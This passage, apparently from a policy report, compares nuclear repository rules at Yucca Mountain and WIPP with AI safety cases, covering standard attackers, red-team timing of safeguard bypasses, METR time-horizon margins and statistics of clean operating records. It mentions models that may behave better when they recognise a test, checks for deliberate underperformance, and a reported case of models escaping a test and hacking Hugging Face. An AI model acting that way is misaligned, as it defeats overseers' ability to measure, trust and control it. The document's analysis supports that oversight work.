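The NRC fixed a range for deep percolation, the rate at which water seeps down through the rock to the repository. For each simulated future, DOE draws one value between 10 and 100 millimetres a year and keeps it for the remaining 990,000 years. The average is 37 millimetres a year. The NRC first proposed a range of 13 to 64, with an average of 32, and widened it after public comments.

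Critics disagreed among themselves about the future climate. Some told EPA that the repository would respond differently to a climate that swings between wet and dry. Others cited research suggesting that human influence on the climate will delay the next ice age by roughly 500,000 years. EPA replied that further research could not remove the uncertainty about timing, and that the effect of a wet period would depend on whether the canisters failed during it. A licensing board could have heard years of expert testimony without resolving the question.

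The scenario doesn't test the effects of changes in percolation. Suppose percolation alternates between long periods at 10 millimetres a year and equally long periods at 64. The average is 37, as in the rule, but a canister that fails in a wet period is exposed to 64. DOE samples values up to 100, so some of its simulated futures are wetter than that throughout. The test therefore covers high flows but misses any damage that a sudden shift from dry to wet would do.

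### Drilling at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a working repository in New Mexico, holds waste from the nuclear weapons programme 655 metres down in a layer of salt that slowly closes around it. The waste includes clothing, tools and sludge, mostly contaminated with small amounts of plutonium. If nobody drills into it, EPA expects no releases over the 10,000-year compliance period. But WIPP lies in the Delaware Basin, a region rich in oil and gas, so nearly all the calculated risk depends on an assumption about drillers.

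Here EPA requires DOE to assume repeated drilling, rather than the single hole assumed at Yucca Mountain. Under its 1996 criteria, which DOE's *Consideration of Drilling Events in Performance Assessments* (2014) reproduces, DOE must count the deep boreholes drilled in the basin over the past 100 years and assume that drilling continues at the same average rate, at random times and places, with today's techniques. Waste that comes up with the drill counts as a release, unlike at Yucca Mountain. As in the Yucca Mountain rule, DOE must assume that the rest of society stays as it is.

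DOE repeats the count for each application to renew WIPP's certification, which falls due about every five years.

| DOE's application | Deep boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 46.8 |
| 2004 | 52.2 |
| 2009 | 58.5, then 59.8 in a revised calculation |
| 2014 | 67.3 |

The rate rose by 44% in 18 years without anyone having to forecast the price of oil, because EPA had fixed the formula and let the rate change.

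However, averaging over a century makes the rate slow to reflect changes in drilling. The basin covers about 23,100 square kilometres, so the rise from 46.8 to 67.3 means DOE counted about 4,700 more deep holes. If drillers kept up the pace of those years, the rate would be somewhere around 120. EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2022) identifies a further delay, which arises because DOE classes new holes as shallow until it receives their depths, although most turn out to be deep.

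Members of the public objected to the rate in the 2004 application and suggested doubling it. EPA judged that DOE had followed the rule, but asked it to repeat the calculation with a rate of about 105. The calculated releases rose a little but stayed well below the limits. A calculation like this shows how much the result depends on the fixed number, and this one gave EPA some reassurance about the growth that followed.

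EPA's rule also left room to argue about what today's practice is. Some commenters said drillers might use compressed air instead of mud to clear the hole, which could blow out more waste and make WIPP fail. EPA investigated and found that air drilling was not common in the basin and would release an amount of waste within the range DOE had already considered.

A later dispute concerned the plugs that drillers leave in abandoned holes. DOE's model assumes that a hole with one continuous plug releases nothing. In its 2019 application, DOE raised its estimate of the share of holes with such plugs from 4% to 40% by basing it on a smaller area around the site, where rules protecting potash deposits apply. EPA found that drillers in that area often obtain waivers from those rules, and that a hole through WIPP would probably qualify for one. It concluded that DOE had not adequately supported the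 change. When EPA went back to the old method, calculated releases rose by 16% at one of the two probability levels it checks and 19% at the other. Both results were still less than a tenth of the limit, so EPA recertified the site. It told DOE to use the old method in future or get approval for a new one.

The cautious assumption isn't always obvious. A tight borehole plug can be worse than a leaky one, because it lets pressure build up in the repository and the next borehole could then bring up more waste. In the 1990s EPA therefore made DOE test tighter plugs as well. If EPA had simply told DOE to assume the worst, DOE might have missed this, because a leaky plug sounds worse.

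The WIPP scenario has large gaps too. DOE does not have to analyse what oil companies do after drilling a hole, such as pumping in fluid to force out more oil. EPA also defined intrusion as inadvertent, which excludes anyone who drills to get at the waste.

### Who answers for the assumption

The later arguments at WIPP were mostly about inputs that EPA had left to DOE. If a developer chooses an input that nobody can check, it will be tempted to choose a favourable one, and the regulator then has to prove that the choice was unreasonable. At Yucca Mountain, the NRC avoided this problem by choosing the range of percolation rates itself.

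Finland went further by limiting releases from the rock, and its regulator built its own assumptions about people into those limits. If the regulator later decides that people near the repository are likely to eat more fish, it has to change the limits, but the developer's calculation of what leaves the rock is still valid. The developer also gains nothing by assuming a more favorable diet. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, developers in many other countries have much of the final responsibility for handling long timescales, and regulators mainly review their approach.

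When a regulator fixes an assumption, people who disagree with it have to object earlier. Nevada and several environmental groups challenged EPA's Yucca Mountain rule in court before DOE applied for a licence, and the D.C. Circuit rejected all their objections except the one about the 10,000-year period. The NRC received 16 individual sets of comments on its own proposal, and more than 3,000 nearly identical letters objecting to the standards it was adopting from EPA. The procedure is fair only if critics get a proper hearing while the regulator is writing the rule, because they will have trouble reopening the question during licensing.

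### A standard attacker for AI

An AI developer also cannot learn from testing its model how many people will try to misuse it, how skilled they will be or how long they will persist. Regulators could set fixed values for some of these quantities in the same way, although this is an inference from the repository rules.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows where such rules could apply. It describes a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they take to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. An "uplift model" then uses these times to estimate the risk. It combines the chance that a novice succeeds after a given amount of work with an estimate of how much work novices are willing to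 do, and compares the result with the risk if the assistant did not exist.

Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 400 hours without the assistant and 150 hours with an unrestricted version of it. If getting past the safeguards takes another 300 hours, the total is 450 and the assistant saves no time. But suppose the red team finds that the safeguards add only 100 hours. The project then takes 250 hours, and the increase in risk depends on how many people would work for 250 hours but not for 400. If 5 people a year would work for 400 hours and 20 would work for 250, the number of successful projects quadruples. If only 6 would work for 250 hours, the number rises by a fifth.

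Nobody can observe how many people would persist for 250 hours, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer experts who estimate 6 people. A regulator could remove this incentive by setting one distribution for all developers, much as the NRC fixed the percolation rate.

| Quantity | In the example safety case | What a rule could do |
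|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Little or no relevant experience | Fix it |
| Attacker's money | Less than $30,000 | Fix it and revise it |
| Time spent on a serious attempt | More than two weeks | Fix it |
| How long attackers persist | Experts' estimate | Fix it, because nobody can measure it |
| Harmful requests | A set designed by experts | Fix the method for choosing them and withhold the contents |
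| Time that the safeguards add | Measured by the red team | Leave it to measurement by testers who meet a set standard |
| Developer's time to correct a problem | One month, as a placeholder | Set a maximum and check it with drills |
| Acceptable risk | A threshold, T | Fix it |

The rule should set assumptions about what testing cannot reveal and leave the rest to evidence. The test is meant to measure how much time the safeguards add, so a regulator that set this figure in advance would be assuming the result.

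A standard attacker covers only part of the risk. Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim that the assistant poses no danger of the relevant kind except by helping novices in one particular way. A developer would need other evidence for that claim, because a test designed around novices provides little information about the danger from a state's intelligence service or from a model that acts on its own.

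In the example, the developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, forecasts the risk one month ahead and promises to correct any problem within a month. The forecast must cover at least the time the developer needs to correct a problem, so a developer that needs three months would have to forecast at least three months ahead. Fixing the attacker doesn't extend the forecast. But if the attacker is the same in January and June, a change in the estimated risk must come from the model, the safeguards or the techniques people use against them. If the attacker could change too, a different estimate might only mean that the developer had consulted different experts.

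### Standard effort and standard preparedness

Test results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. A regulator could fix that effort, for example at two specialists, four weeks and $100,000 of computing. Companies' scores would then be easier to compare, and a developer could not get a reassuring result by stopping early.

The rule should fix how much effort testers spend but not which techniques they use. In the earlier example, a model scored 30 on a dangerous-capability test in January and 42 at the end of March, when testers used the newest methods. If a rule had required the January methods, the score in March would still have been 30, and nobody would have noticed that the safety case was failing. EPA's rule at WIPP avoids a similar mistake by requiring DOE to update its drilling rate and its description of drilling practice for every application.

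The third candidate is public preparedness. The harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack depends on how quickly organisations repair their software, and the harm from a biological attack depends on vaccines, hospitals and disease surveillance. A developer might claim that these defences will improve before its model becomes dangerous. Regulators could require developers to assume the defences that exist on the day of the assessment, just as EPA forbids DOE to count on a cure for cancer.

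Over a claim period of a few months, this assumption might be roughly true. But EPA assumed that knowledge would neither grow nor decline, and AI regulators should not copy that. Nobody can say whether drillers in the year 50,000 will know more or less than drillers today, but attackers will almost certainly know more about a model six months after its release than on the first day. A sensible rule would assume that defences stay constant while attackers' techniques improve. If defences were getting worse, for instance because a government had closed its disease surveillance programme, the developer should have to account for that too.

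### When the thing under test can react

Plutonium dissolves at the same rate whether regulators assume one borehole or fifty, and a driller looking for water or oil is not searching for the thinnest part of a canister. But most of the people in an AI safety case want what is inside, and EPA left such people out of its WIPP rule. They look for the weakest point and tell each other when they find one. A novice may be able to copy an expert's published technique in minutes, so a standard attacker with "little experience" has to be given access to whatever others have made public. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by letting the red team draw on social media and black markets, as real users would.

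Attackers may also plan around the standard. If everyone knows that developers test safeguards against people with less than $30,000, a group with $60,000 can expect that nobody has tested them against attackers with that much money.

Developers react as well. When DOE designs a tougher canister because of the borehole scenario, the repository scores better on that scenario and also becomes safer against many other threats. An AI developer that knows the harmful requests in a test can raise its model's score by training it to refuse them, but the model may still answer similar requests.

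The model itself may behave better when it recognises a test. Car regulators had a similar problem in 2015, when the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. Volkswagen designed its cars to do this, but a model could learn to do it without anyone intending it. Clymer and colleagues list the absence of such behaviour among the claims a developer must support.

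### Hidden variants, revision and outside choice

One remedy is to publish how severe the test is but withhold its contents. Developers would know the attacker's skill, budget and time, and the general kinds of request, but not the requests themselves. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told carmakers that it would add new tests, without saying what they were.

Secrecy prevents the public from checking and challenging the requests. At WIPP, members of the public could argue that the drilling rate was too low because the number was not secret. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers see each set of requests and publishing the harmless parts once the set is no longer in use. Hidden variants work best against a developer that trains for the test. They are less effective against a model that recognises testing in general, because a new request in a familiar setting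 may still look like a test.

Regular revision deals with attackers who improve. The experience at WIPP suggests fixing a formula and putting new observations into it, though over a far shorter period than a century. For AI, a possible observation is the price of a working attack. In the example safety case, the developer pays people to report weaknesses, and buys weaknesses on the black market if the price falls within a novice's reach. If the price drops from $50,000 to $20,000 in three months, the standard attacker, whose budget is still $30,000, can now afford an attack that the last safety case assumed was out of reach. The regulator should treat such a drop as a trigger for revision and not wait for the next scheduled one.

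Revision also gives developers a chance to weaken the test, and the dispute over borehole plugs shows how a regulator can respond. A developer that changes its method should report results under both the old and new methods. Then, if the score falls from 42 to 35 on the day the method changes, reviewers can compare the two results and see that the model has not become less capable.

Someone other than the developer should choose the scenario. Developers know more about their models than any regulator does, and they should be able to comment on the assumptions, but they benefit if the standard attacker is assumed to have little money and to give up easily. The division of work at Yucca Mountain would suit AI fairly well. One public body could decide what kind of attacker to consider, a technical body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could set and revise the numbers, and the developer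 would run the calculation and defend its measurements.

A public body that takes responsibility for an assumption can also get it wrong, and every developer then makes the same mistake. A developer might also stop looking for threats outside the standard, since passing the official test is enough. Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to report any attacker they find who exceeds the standard. They could also repeat the calculation with the fixed numbers doubled, as EPA asked DOE to do at WIPP. If a safety case passes for an attacker with $30,000 and two weeks but fails for one with $60,000 and four weeks, the approval depends heavily on the chosen budget. The developer then needs stronger safeguards or a shorter claim period.

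## How fast AI progress uses up a safety margin

An inability argument expires once the model, or any successor the argument covers, can cause the harm. In the earlier example, a developer estimated that date by assuming a test score would rise by no more than 2 points a month. But some measures of AI ability grow exponentially, and the time left then depends on how many times the measure must double to reach the dangerous level.

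### How long a margin lasts

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A ten-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are; the model usually works several times faster than a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months.

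Suppose a developer's best model has a horizon of 10 hours, and experts think a model would become dangerous at 40. The capability margin, M, is 4. If the doubling time is D months, the horizon after t months is 10 × 2^(t/D), which reaches 40 when 2^(t/D) = 4. In general, the margin lasts for

T = D × log₂ M

where log₂ M is the number of doublings between the model and the danger line. A fourfold margin is two doublings, so at 3.6 months each it lasts 7.2 months. The time runs from the date of the test, not from the date when somebody approves the safety case. If the review takes two months, only 5.2 months remain.

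When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised its figures using more tasks and found that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, or about 4.3 months, down from its earlier estimate of 165 days. At the 131-day pace, a safety margin lasts about 60% as long as it would at the seven-month pace.

| | Doubling every 7 months (early 2025) | Every 4.3 months (January 2026) | Every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
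|---|---|---|---|
| A fourfold margin lasts | 14 months | 8.6 months | 7.2 months |
| Time left after a two-month review | 12 months | 6.6 months | 5.2 months |
| Growth in six months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Margin needed for a 12-month claim after a two-month review | 4 times | 9.5 times | 15 times |

A developer with a fourfold margin in March 2025 could have allowed two months for review and then claimed a year of safety. If the true doubling time was 4.3 months, the margin ran out more than five months before the claimed year ended. When one of the European Code's six-monthly reports is due, the newest models could be three times as capable as those in the last report.

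Widening the margin adds little time. Doubling it makes it last only one doubling time longer, so at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, even a hundredfold margin lasts only about two years. Slower progress helps much more. If the doubling time went back to 7.2 months, every margin would last twice as long.

### One model or a whole programme

The 3.6-month figure measures progress from one public model to the next. A released model improves only through better prompts and tools, more computing power for each task, or further training. A safety case for one released model can therefore usually hold for longer than a claim about the developer's whole programme, which must also cover every new model.

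How much longer is hard to say. METR (2026) mentions research on how time horizons change with the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, but there seems to be no published estimate of how quickly a model's ability doubles after release. Testers could measure this fairly easily by running a year-old model, with its weights unchanged, on the same tasks with the best tools from a year ago and the best tools from now. Without such measurements, the developer has to assume a pace. A fourfold margin lasts two years if better tools double a released model's ability every year, but only one year if they double it every six months.

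One way to handle this is the two-part buffer in Buhl and colleagues' 2024 illustration. One part allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and the other for additional training that uses more than 10% of the computing power spent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Once the model's gains exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues offered this as a sketch and did not claim that such a case would be good enough even for near-future models.

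The one-year buffer is the amount of improvement the developer expects in a year, which may take more or less time to arrive. Suppose the danger line is four times the model's tested ability, and the developer expects better tools to double that ability in a year. The buffer is then a factor of two. If new tools produce the doubling in five months, the buffer is used up and the developer has to start a new safety case in month five. The model is still a factor of two below the danger line, so at that pace the developer has five more months to write the new case or add safeguards. A fixed one-year term would have let the old case stand until month twelve, two months after the model reached the danger line.

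The developer has to keep testing the released model with new tools to know when the buffer is gone. The developer can enforce the limit on further training more easily, at least while it keeps the weights private, because it knows how much computing power it has used.

For a claim about the whole programme, even 3.6 months may be too slow, because Kinniment and colleagues measured public models and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public data on Anthropic's models could fit a single jump at the release of its Mythos model, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. When METR included the most recent of them, the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

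### How earlier judgements fared

Dated forecasts let us check whether past trends were a good guide. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from then on, the best models would have reached about ten and a half hours by November 2026, and if it had doubled every 131 days, they would have reached nearly 28. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could by then manage up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The close match is partly luck, because METR had changed its tasks and its January estimate of 131 days already drew on several months of data from after GPT-5. Still, the original seven-month figure would have predicted less than half of the actual horizon.

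METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its GPT-5 evaluation as a step forward in assessing whether a new model, "or near-future models", might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, partly to check that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether the test results could be misleading. GPT-5 caused no such catastrophe, but a judgement about its successors is harder to check because "near-future" has no end date. In July 2026, about eleven months after the evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. At one doubling every 131 days, time horizons would have grown nearly sixfold by then, so an assessment from August 2025 could hardly still apply.

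The same progress report warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. That warning proved right within nine months. By May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. If a test can no longer show how far a model is below the danger line, a safety case can lose its evidence even while the model is still below that line.

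A judgement in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report aged faster. The company's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

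The public statement was technically true, since the estimate of 1.97 was below the threshold of 2, but it gave readers the impression of a margin where there was almost none. The margin was about 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and no reviewer should accept a claim period of any length on that basis. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

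### When the doubling time keeps shrinking

The formula assumes that D stays the same throughout the claim period. Much of the evidence against this assumption comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took eleven weeks and drew on the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

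Halving the 3.6 months in response to this finding would be a mistake, because METR's doubling time comes from models that companies released during much the same period and probably already includes part of the speed-up. The finding matters more for future values of D, which may get smaller while a safety case is in force if AI is speeding up the work that produces better AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through what a doubled pace of progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress also comes from using more computing power for training, so algorithms alone would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so under a simple model their effective labour has to grow by the square of that speedup, or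 four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

On Cotra's reasoning, the gains may compound as each better model speeds up work on the next, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same reasoning allows that ideas may keep getting harder to find, in which case AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain the present pace.

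Long claims are much more sensitive to this uncertainty than short ones. Suppose each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. A fourfold margin then lasts 3.6 + 2.9 = 6.5 months, only three weeks less than with a constant doubling time. A sixteenfold margin lasts 10.6 months, down from 14.4. The doubling times add up to at most 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 18 months, so no margin, however wide, can last longer than that.

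The 80% figure is only an illustration. METR (2026) noted in January that there is a good argument that horizons will grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that could do anything a person can do would have an infinite horizon. It added that there is little data on how sharply the curve would bend. When METR tested different curves in March 2025, steady doubling fitted the record much better than a curve that rises to infinity. This is a good reason to use the simple formula for the next few months, but not for the next few years.

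Outsiders can't easily find out how fast a particular company is progressing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A safety case about a whole programme therefore depends on a rate of progress that the company has a commercial reason to hide. A reviewer with full access could at least publish a doubling time, with a range, and keep the evidence behind it confidential.

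### How wrong the margin can be

The formula also needs a danger line on the same scale as the test, and companies rarely provide one. Most of the thresholds collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are described in words. One threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, while xAI and the start-up Magic relied more on benchmark scores. Somebody has to turn "significantly help" into a number before anyone can calculate a margin, and different experts will choose different numbers.

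Each doubling or halving of the danger line moves the end date by 3.6 months, whatever the size of the margin. If the danger line in the example is 20 hours instead of 40, the margin lasts 3.6 months, and a two-month review leaves less than seven weeks of it.

The model's own horizon is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change a 7.2-month claim by about three weeks at most. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the danger line doesn't move, the true margin could then be between 1.7 and 9.2 when the measured margin is four, and it could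 last between about 3 and 11.5 months. Part of the error cancels out if the experts use the same human timings to set the danger line.

Smaller choices also affect how long the claim can hold. According to ErnestScribbler, counting the attempts at which people failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would shorten the claim by one to two months. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would lengthen the claim by about five weeks. For a claim of a few months, estimates of the model's present distance from danger are usually a larger source of error than estimates of the speed of progress.

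Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, so the problem affects the historical trend more than a margin between 10 and 40 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again among tasks that take people weeks.

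A different problem is that METR's tasks are mostly about software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models on the results. Models still do worse where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

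*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and argues that the gap with real work is enormous. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace, so a developer might be tempted to add 18 months to the period its safety case claims to cover.

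That would be reasonable only if the harm required the same kind of messy, reliable work as a research job. Hacking is much more like METR's tasks, because a hacker can see immediately whether an attack has worked. An attacker may also need to succeed only once. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third and never completed another third. A model can therefore do some dangerous tasks long before its average performance reaches the level considered dangerous. Building a biological weapon involves some laboratory work and slow feedback, so METR's doubling time may well be too short for it. In that case, the developer should measure progress on tests of that particular skill rather than borrow a figure from software or assume a slower one.

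Finally, progress may come in jumps. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August report that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If a new model has three times the horizon of the last, it uses up 5.7 months of expected progress at once, and what remains of a fourfold margin lasts six weeks. A developer can protect its claim from such jumps by limiting it to named models, so that each new model needs its own safety case before anyone uses it. That doesn't help if the jump comes from a new technique that works on models already in use.

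## What tests and past use show about future behaviour

The margin formula helps only while a model lacks a dangerous ability. Once it has one, a safety case has to rely on how the model behaves and how well its safeguards work. The most obvious evidence is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Engineers have long had to ask how much that proves, and there are fairly definite statistical answers.

### The rule of three

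Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. A trial could be a single request, and a failure could be a harmful answer. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

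(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A model that passes a thousand tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. A large company can run that many if computers write the requests and check the answers.

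No company can do the same for catastrophes. To show that it meets Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year, a developer would need 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷, or 30 million, years of operation without a catastrophe. Running many copies at once doesn't shorten this time, because the limit applies to all the copies together. If a million copies will be in use, testing a million copies for a year provides one year of evidence about that deployment.

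Self-driving cars present an easier version of the problem. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. Strigini (2021) points out that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

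### The chance that the next period goes well

A reviewer deciding whether to extend a safety case needs to know how likely the system is to get through the next period without failing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives this probability for a system that fails at random at a constant but unknown rate, λ.

They start with a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible before any testing. For a given λ, the chance of running for a time t without a failure is e^(−λt). After a clean run of that length, high failure rates have become less plausible, and the probability density for λ is t × e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further time s is e^(−λs), averaged over the values of λ that remain plausible:

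∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

If s equals t, the probability of no failure during s is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of doing so for another year. For 99% confidence, s can be no more than t/99, so ten million sessions without a failure support a claim about only the next 101,000. A service with a million sessions a day would collect that record in ten days, and the claim would cover less than two and a half hours of further use.

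A flat prior is very pessimistic, because it makes a failure rate between 9 and 10 an hour as likely as one between 0 and 1. Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic" and also consider an engineer with good reason to trust the system. In one of their examples, the system needs a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the engineer can test it for only a thousand. To be 50% confident after the test, the engineer must have been about 46% confident before it, so the test added only about four percentage points.

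A developer's good record with earlier products doesn't add much either. If n earlier products have all met the standard, and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company whose ten earlier models all met the standard, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of failure is roughly what "unlikely" means in ordinary speech. Anthropic cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that its current ones have no severe hidden flaw. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

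To check a target such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, testers would need to observe more than 100,000 years of flight. The target isn't excessive, because even if every aircraft met it, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. Because testing couldn't show that software met such a target, aviation regulators judged software on whether its developers had followed good practice. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needed separate protection.

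The nuclear approach looks better suited to AI. A developer can test a safeguard against 30,000 attacks and, if none succeeds, use the rule of three to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Two such safeguards would both fail on fewer than 1 in 100 million attacks if their failures were independent. However, when researchers had separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. A prompt that tricks a model may also trick the AI monitoring it, especially if the two have similar training.

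### Building confidence in stages

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini ask how much further a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level. They call that amount of use the "confidence horizon". Under their approach, a developer starts on a small scale, and each stage completed without a mishap justifies a larger one.

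The method starts from how confident the developer was, before any use, that the system has no flaw that could cause the mishap. It assumes nothing else about the failure rate and takes the worst case. Suppose the prior confidence is 82%, the system has completed ten million clean sessions, and the developer wants to run ten million more. A flaw that causes mishaps often would almost certainly have shown up already, and one that causes them very rarely probably won't show up in the next ten million sessions. The worst case is a flaw between these, with about a 48% chance of having stayed hidden so far. After the clean record, the probability that the system has this flaw falls from 18% to about 9.5%. If the system has the flaw, the chance of a mishap in the next ten million sessions is about 52%, so the overall risk is about 5%.

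The table scales their results to a record of ten million sessions.

| Further sessions claimed | Prior confidence needed for 95% confidence in no mishap | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 7% | 53% |
| 2 million | 50% | 86% |
| 10 million | 82% | 96% |
| 50 million | 92% | 98% |
| 1 billion | 95% | 99% |

A clean record noticeably raises confidence in a safety claim that covers a short period, but adds almost nothing to one that covers a period a hundred times as long as the record. For the longer claim, the developer has to be nearly as confident before seeing the record as after it.

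In one example of a staged rollout, a company has 80% prior confidence in its cars and requires 90% confidence that there will be no mishap. Each stage can then involve up to three times as much driving as all earlier stages combined. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there were no mishaps, it would then have 13 car-months of experience and could run nine cars for about four more months.

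The prior confidence has to come from the rest of the safety case. Bishop and colleagues think it could be high for a mine truck with a simple, thoroughly checked emergency brake, but not for a car on public roads, because the car's control system is complex and depends on machine learning. For the car, they replace "no flaw" with "a failure rate below some very small number", which still requires evidence from simulations, inspection and other tests. Nobody has comparable evidence about the alignment of a frontier model. Prior confidence can also be badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle's software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of safety assessments that failed.

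Even with good prior evidence, the method can't show that the risk of catastrophe is below a limit of 1 in 10 million. When reviewers start with a small estimate of the chance that the model has a catastrophic flaw, a clean record equal in length to the period the claim covers reduces the worst-case risk to only about a quarter of that estimate. To meet the limit, their initial estimate would have to be less than about 4 in 10 million. The method is much more useful for mishaps that a developer can survive and learn from, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. But a single mishap of this kind removes the confidence built up so far, and the developer then needs a different argument.

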